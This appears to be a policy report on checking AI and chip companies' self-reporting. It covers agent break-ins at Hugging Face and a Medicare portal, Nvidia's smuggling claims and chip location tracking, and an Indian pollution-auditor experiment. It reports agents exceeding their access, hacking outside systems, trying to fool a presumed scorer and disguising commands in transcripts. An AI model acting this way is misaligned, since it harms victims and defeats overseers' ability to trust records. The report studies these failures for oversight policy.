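3. **5 July.** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI shut it down, made fixes and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted the tests on 7 July, when the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

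Agents had internet access again on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files containing Hugging Face credentials, which its agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was the attacker.

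OpenAI published the news quickly, a day later. But we can learn little from this case about whether a company would report something that nobody else could find. Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation, and might well have identified the attacker without help. OpenAI (2026) headlined its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which leaves out who caused the incident.

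### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is a better test of self-reporting because the victim had not noticed anything. An internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It failed to get private data from one government institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

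Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. All the times are Australian:

- **19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m.** The agent gets into the portal.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
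- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.** The agency's security team finds the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- **15 September.** The team confirms the vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after the email. The email came 83 days after the break-in, which happened on 19 June Australian time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which would make the delay 84 days.

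OpenAI failed to detect what its agent had done for up to 54 of those 83 days, and after finding out, it failed to tell the agency for at least 29 more. A legal reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring, and a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI also had a more direct way to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman may not have known about the incident then. He later admitted to Albanese that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale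 pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC.

OpenAI's notice was slow, but Services Australia began investigating only because of it. The Australian government might never have found out if the company had not done its own search.

### What companies admitted against their own interest

OpenAI's technical report contains several admissions that no outsider could have forced the company to make at the time. The most damaging is probably the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings, which Axios learned about from OpenAI.

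The report also discloses that on 19 July agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and may have exposed some internal infrastructure to the internet. One of the models involved belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch, though OpenAI stressed that the two were distinct models with different later training. OpenAI probably would not have mentioned this connection if it cared only about sales.

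On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Meta had reported a similar escape. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government sites and that one had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

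These disclosures count in favour of self-reporting because they show that companies will sometimes publish embarrassing facts without a court order, and in far more technical detail than a legislator would know to ask for. The timing is less reassuring, since the public learned of the earliest of Anthropic's three cases at least three months after it happened.

### The outside review by METR and Redwood

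OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a review that OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of both documents. Most of the other details below come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

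| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's review |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onwards |
| Who did the work | OpenAI, with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike | Three researchers, over six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Access | OpenAI's own systems, records and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers; no use of the main model and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
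| Payment | OpenAI engaged its advisers | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Control over the text | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, but OpenAI could remove anything not already public |

The reviewers added much more detail about the agents' behavior. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but they thought an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they tried to fool it. OpenAI was not actually using such a scorer.

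The review also emphasizes a different motive from the one in OpenAI's report. OpenAI describes agents that thought Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, while METR and Redwood concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked. If they are right, hiding the answer keys better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. All the examples were small and easy to spot, and the reviewers saw no agent succeed in rewriting its transcript. The finding still matters for any kind of self-reporting, because companies that investigate incidents, and anyone who checks their work, rely on these records.

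The reviewers could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One copy described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR and Redwood did not catch the model lying but acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had.

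### What the reviewers could not examine

METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind the day before it agreed the terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, including how the agents' motives arose in training. The agreement of 29 July covered seven questions, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

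OpenAI added the seventh question, whether ExploitGym's design had contributed to the behaviour. It had, because the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. This finding was useful, but it also shifts some attention from OpenAI's models to the test.

The reviewers did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its plans to fix the problems either. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and were not asked to confirm its claims. For a government, this is the most important gap, because it has mainly OpenAI's word for the warnings in May and June, the decision not to stop the test, and the date on which OpenAI first suspected its own agents.

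OpenAI's control over the text seems to have done limited damage. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version of the review, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR and Redwood stated that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls.

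Commenters on the forum LessWrong were harsher about *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One called the team much too small and the scope much too narrow. Another argued that no other industry would call such a review independent, because OpenAI could refuse to invite the reviewers back. The reviewers' first visit was supposed to last two days and produced about 285 transcripts. They did depend on OpenAI for further access, but both times they complained about gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more. A reviewer with a legal right to the records would not have had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to provide them.

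### The official inquiries

Australia responded most firmly. HeadTopics reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to create a regulator that can test models and fine companies, and to require companies to report incidents within a fixed time. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties. The government may also make it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from causing harm. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

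OpenAI is unlikely to face any consequences. The break-in reportedly broke no Australian law, and the federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Australia currently lets companies decide whether to report such break-ins. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

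In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies over the summer. In October it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. According to Engadget, it also asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. These demands could produce the internal records that METR and Redwood were not allowed to examine. But a consumer protection case depends on whether a company misled or harmed its customers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, not working for customers. There was no sign of any findings by December.

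Senators had fewer powers to back up their questions. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) describes separate requests from members of both parties. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due 1 October. Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour.

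The evidence for Hawley's charge is in OpenAI's own report, which gives companies a reason to publish less. Australia's plan to protect companies that report promptly could weaken that incentive, though too much protection would let companies escape punishment for carelessness by reporting it.

Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September, where METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Several senators agreed, but *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley wanted to make companies pay for damage done by recklessly designed agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* adds that he rejected any role for the companies in writing the rules.

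The GAO's undercover test prompted the next Senate hearings, which are due in the new year. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced a plan for an attack in under 12 hours. The GAO noted that the details were not new and many were available online. Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. Congress could get the GAO's finding without trusting any developer, but the same method would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack, because outsiders cannot run a company's internal tests.

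### Why nobody knows how many incidents went unreported

An incident becomes public only if somebody detects it and somebody then discloses it. Hugging Face detected one attack because its security was good enough. Services Australia missed an intrusion that OpenAI found only by going back through old records. If the victim misses an intrusion and the developer doesn't search for it, or searches badly, the public count won't include it.

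OpenAI's search for other incidents could easily have missed some. The METR and Redwood reviewers used roughly $300 worth of computing per transcript and still expected to have missed errors. OpenAI searched billions of runs. Most were probably far shorter than those transcripts, but examining one billion runs at $300 each would cost $300 billion, so OpenAI must have used a much cheaper and presumably cruder method.

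The number of incidents a company reports is therefore a poor measure of how safe it is. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than one that does not. Google was not among the companies that Infosecurity Magazine listed as having reported an escape from a test. The public record is consistent with Google's models having behaved better, with Google not having detected an escape, and with Google not having disclosed one. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so the well-known cases are not a complete list.

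In principle, researchers could estimate how many incidents were missed by comparing two independent searches. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose a developer found 20 incidents, the affected organisations found 10, and 5 were on both lists. The developer would have found half of the incidents that the organisations found. If it had also found half of all incidents, the total would be about 40, including 15 that neither had found.

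The method fails if the searches influence each other or if both tend to miss the same kind of incident. Both problems are likely here. OpenAI recorded the Medicare case about three weeks after it learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack, and that discovery may have prompted the search. A quiet intrusion that does no damage is also easy for everyone to miss. To make even a rough estimate, an outside investigator would need a developer's full log of incidents, including the ones it judged too minor to report.

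## Chip makers and export controls

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia designs many of the best ones. The United States restricts exports of these chips to keep China's military and AI developers from using them. To sell a restricted chip in China, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules.

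Whether the controls work depends on where the chips end up, how capable the permitted ones are, and whether a ban speeds up China's own chip industry. Officials get their information on each of these from a different mix of sources:

| Fact | From the seller | From the government's own inspectors | From outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips end up | Customer records and visits after delivery | Commerce Department investigations and Justice Department subpoenas | Journalists who find restricted chips in China |
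| How capable a permitted chip is | Published specifications | Tests of the chip | Tests by anyone who can buy one |
| Whether a ban speeds up Chinese rivals | Forecasts, often in private meetings | Little, since nobody can inspect a forecast | Competing forecasts, and the Chinese government's behaviour |

A chip's performance is the easiest thing to check, so a seller would gain little by misdescribing it. Officials could in principle also check where a chip is, but they have relied heavily on Nvidia to tell them.

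### Nvidia's assurances about smuggling

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The same month, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), put the number of chips that get past the controls at tens of thousands a year. That figure is rough, because smugglers don't report their sales.

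Criminal cases provided further evidence. Reuters reported in 2025 that Singapore had charged three people with fraud in a case involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* notes that US prosecutors later charged smuggling rings. These charges don't prove guilt, but they make the claim that there was "no evidence" hard to defend.

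The best test of Nvidia's assurances is the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them to China, which the company denies.

| Date | What Huang or Nvidia said | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | There was "no evidence" of smuggling | Huang had known since "sometime in 2024" that governments were investigating Megaspeed |
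| June 2025 | No public statement about Megaspeed | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| November 2025 | The company had found "no diversion" of chips to China | The ban on Megaspeed was five months old |
| October 2026 | Known diversion was insignificant, a drop in the ocean | The Justice Department had taken over the Megaspeed case |
| December 2026 | "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" | Huang was testifying to the Senate under oath |

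Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* is the source for what Huang knew in 2024 and for the November statement. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) quotes his admission to the Senate.

Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because of a visit to one of its data centres, where some employees did not want Nvidia's staff to examine the systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Resisting an inspection does not prove smuggling, and Huang said he learned of the ban only "sometime later", so he may not have known about it in November. But a company can truthfully report that it found no diversion even when a customer made it difficult to look, and an official who heard only that result would not have known about the difficulty.

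Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether his earlier statements about Megaspeed were true. He did not answer yes or no, but said that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips. CBS News reports that he still did not believe it, though he acknowledged that Megaspeed may have been smuggling in 2025.

Outsiders found some of the strongest physical evidence. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* relays a Bloomberg report that servers with Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than any Nvidia is allowed to sell to China, were found in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

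Nvidia's main reply is that the amounts are small. The statement from October, in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), compares known diversion with all the computing capacity China already has, which would make almost any amount of smuggling look small. The comparison also counts only detected cases and ignores quality, even though smugglers can supply chips that China cannot legally buy.

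Huang also argued that the smuggling happens "down the road from our customers' customers' customers". This describes the problem fairly, but it is hard to reconcile with an earlier claim, which Warren put to him, that he knew where every Nvidia chip was.

### Who was checking

Nvidia deserves some credit for stopping sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not add the company to the Entity List, which names firms that need a licence to buy advanced American technology, until 23 November 2026, 17 months later.

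The Commerce Department had investigated, though. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that the department's agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The department then handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. The transfer could mean that a powerful company had an inconvenient regulator removed from the case, or that officials considered it serious enough for criminal investigators. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

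It was unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for compliance. Huang privately told House members that it was Tim Teter, the general counsel. Teter told them the next day that "it really wasn't him", according to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Nvidia had announced two days before Teter's interview that it would hire a chief compliance officer.

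Huang also had a personal interest in a customer his company was vouching for, and officials knew of no disclosure he had made about it. In November 2026 he acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, which Beijing denies. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump intervened. Nobody has shown that the relationship changed how Nvidia treated Megaspeed, and Nvidia banned the company during the period when Huang said the affair took place.

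The Justice Department has more ways to check a company's claims than a regulator reading system cards. It has sent Nvidia subpoenas, some of them months ago. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the investigations told NPR the company was cooperating and prosecutors did not regard it as a target.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

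Nvidia responded to successive export controls by designing weaker chips for China that met the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, then reversed course in July. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue. The government would therefore earn money from sales that its officials had to approve.

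Huang then argued for selling China better chips. "We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China," he told reporters in December 2025, saying Chinese customers would not accept them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). The administration agreed that month to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Blackwell, to approved Chinese customers. One condition was that enough H200s remained for buyers in the United States.

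Huang's main argument is that sales make China dependent on American technology, while a ban forces Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Today Headline's *Nvidia raises concerns about Huawei’s growing AI chip capabilities with US lawmakers* reports that Nvidia executives had made a similar point about Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at a closed meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Members of the administration have also backed the argument.

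Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China will help the US. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagrees, and wrote in January 2026 that the sales would boost China's domestic industry (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Both companies have a stake in the question, because Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

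The Chinese government's behaviour is better evidence than either forecast. In August 2026 Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Beijing had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China. If China limits its own purchases, selling it American chips is less likely to make it dependent on them. But a government that turns away good foreign chips would probably build up its own chip industry whatever Washington did, so the harm from a ban may also be smaller than Huang suggests.

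In July 2026 a US official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China*. This may well have been accurate, since no approved chips had shipped by May. But in November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. About a quarter of them (225,000) were for Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A legislator who heard only the testimony would have had little idea how many chips the government was prepared to allow.

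Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. It still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, who is close to Trump. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this justifies investigating capture but doesn't prove it, because some officials shared Huang's view of the competition with China. Nvidia has not got everything it might want, since Trump has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell chips to China.

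The Gain AI Act is a clearer case of a company influencing the text of a bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the measure removed from the annual defence bill. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. At the Senate hearing a year later, Huang said that the best chips should go to American companies first. He said he did not recall calling Banks's bill "detrimental" and did not know its details.

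### Private meetings and public testimony

Huang met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025. Democrats, who were not included, called for him to testify in public. When Warren invited him to a hearing of the same committee in June 2026, he replied that he was "unable to attend", Bell reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declines invitation to testify*.

In his letter declining the Senate hearing, Huang invited committee members to visit Nvidia's headquarters in California instead. Warren replied that the public deserved answers in a public forum, and that if Huang had time for a dinner at Mar-a-Lago and a trip to Beijing, he could find time for Congress. NBC News found no record that Huang had ever testified, according to People Matters' *Nvidia CEO declines Senate hearing on AI leadership and export controls*.

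A visit to Nvidia's headquarters might have taught senators more about chips than a hearing would. But the company would have chosen what to show them, nobody would have been under oath, and the public would have had no transcript to compare with later statements.

Huang finally testified on 3 December, as the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

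Two days earlier, House members had questioned Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours. Meeks told reporters that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, but had not specifically said that Nvidia's had. Mast said the most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Public questioning under oath produced a plainer admission about smuggling than 18 months of press statements had, but it was much less effective at establishing what the company had known and when.

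### How a chip could show where it is

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The method that has attracted the most attention is "ping-based" verification, in which a chip answers a signal over the internet. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version that relies on the time the answer takes:

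1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location, say Singapore, sends a message to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia.
2. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key, which proves which chip is answering.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.
4. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the delay is *t* and the speed of light is *c*, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2.

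Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is roughly 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a message from a chip that is where it should be. The method also cannot locate a chip that is offline, though inspectors would have a reason to visit if a chip stopped responding. Someone who extracted the chip's key could also try to reply from another machine near the server. The Foundation for American Innovation's paper *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that a smuggler supplying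 a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

Even perfect tracking would not stop a Chinese developer from renting computing power on chips in Malaysia, because the chips would not move and would all pass the location test.

### The argument over tracking

Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. A hidden way into a chip could help hackers as well as governments. Nvidia might also lose customers over even a harmless tracker, since China's cybersecurity agency has questioned it about possible backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that would hinder how a chip works. That answers the objection about kill switches better than the worry about how Chinese buyers would react.

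The industry also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, by his account, they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for the claim.

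But public evidence supports him. Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres, two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. Nvidia had presented a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, three months before the association's letter, and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in. The association's doubts had some basis, because tracking chips for a cooperative customer is easier than catching a smuggler who tampers with them, but they poorly reflected what Nvidia, its most important member, could do.

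On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, compared with the nearly 880,000 that the US Commerce Department had approved for China alone.

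| Arrangement | Who makes the assessment | Who can check it, and with what access | What follows if it is false or the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's screening of customers | Nvidia | Commerce and Justice Department investigators, with subpoenas | Nvidia stops sales; the government can blacklist the buyer or prosecute |
| Fleet Intelligence | The customer, with Nvidia's tool | Government auditors, with the location records | Nvidia's announcement sets no penalty |
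| Chip Security Act | The company, using a mechanism the Commerce Department requires | The Commerce Department | Officials learn that chips are missing but cannot switch them off |

Inspections are an alternative for chips that do not connect to the internet. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would allow "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should instead be random or come at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move evidence beforehand. She says she has no legal expertise, but her point is sound, and Megaspeed's reluctance to show Nvidia its systems suggests why it matters.

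The same text requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. The government would need to know what is feasible, and Nvidia knows that better than anyone. A company could weaken the rule without breaking it by saying one thing in a meeting and letting its trade association write another.

### The bills and rules in December 2026

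By 4 December congressional leaders and Scott had agreed to put three bills in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one:

- **The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
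- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft that made the ban permanent. The White House helped to write provisions against Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), though it had not endorsed the bill.
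- **The Match Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by companies in allied countries, such as ASML of the Netherlands. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies will need American permission instead.

The Commerce Department has already started to restrict remote access. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that since 19 November a company has needed a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China. The operator of an existing data centre may need one too. To enforce this, officials have to know who is renting the chips, and they can learn that from the data centre's own records but not from a location signal.

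Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to answer the Senate committee's questions about export controls in public on 17 December. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

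## What paid auditors and delegated inspection did in other industries

The White House accord of 2026 lets each AI company choose and pay the auditor who will check its controls. It is too early to tell how well this will work, but companies in many other industries also hire their own auditors. In one of those industries, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effects.

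### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in western India, has had private pollution audits since 1996. A court order requires plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The written safeguards seemed strict, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

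However, the plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

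1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study. This covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
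4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the usual system, where auditors had no reason to expect them. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

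### How much the auditors had been hiding

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of boiler smoke. But 59% of the colleges' own readings were over the limit. Most of the auditors' numbers were just below it, low enough to pass but not so low that they would look suspicious.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
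| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with the colleges | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though it did not end them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants than at the others. The same firms reported more honestly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. An AI company that hires an auditor with a good reputation may still get a flattering report if the auditor wants to be hired again.

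### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

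The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had violated the rules before.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This makes sense because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator ordered a plant's power cut off or warned of closure in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

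Under the White House accord, an honest auditor could give an AI company's board useful information. But the accord has no outside penalty, so the company would not face the pressure that made Gujarat's worst polluters clean up.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. The bonuses began a year after the rest, and reported pollution at the reformed plants then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate. But the bonuses began at every reformed plant at once, so anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also explain the rise.

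Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher fee without doing better audits. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some checks. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A government that paid AI auditors from a common fund while letting the companies pick them could not count on the same result.

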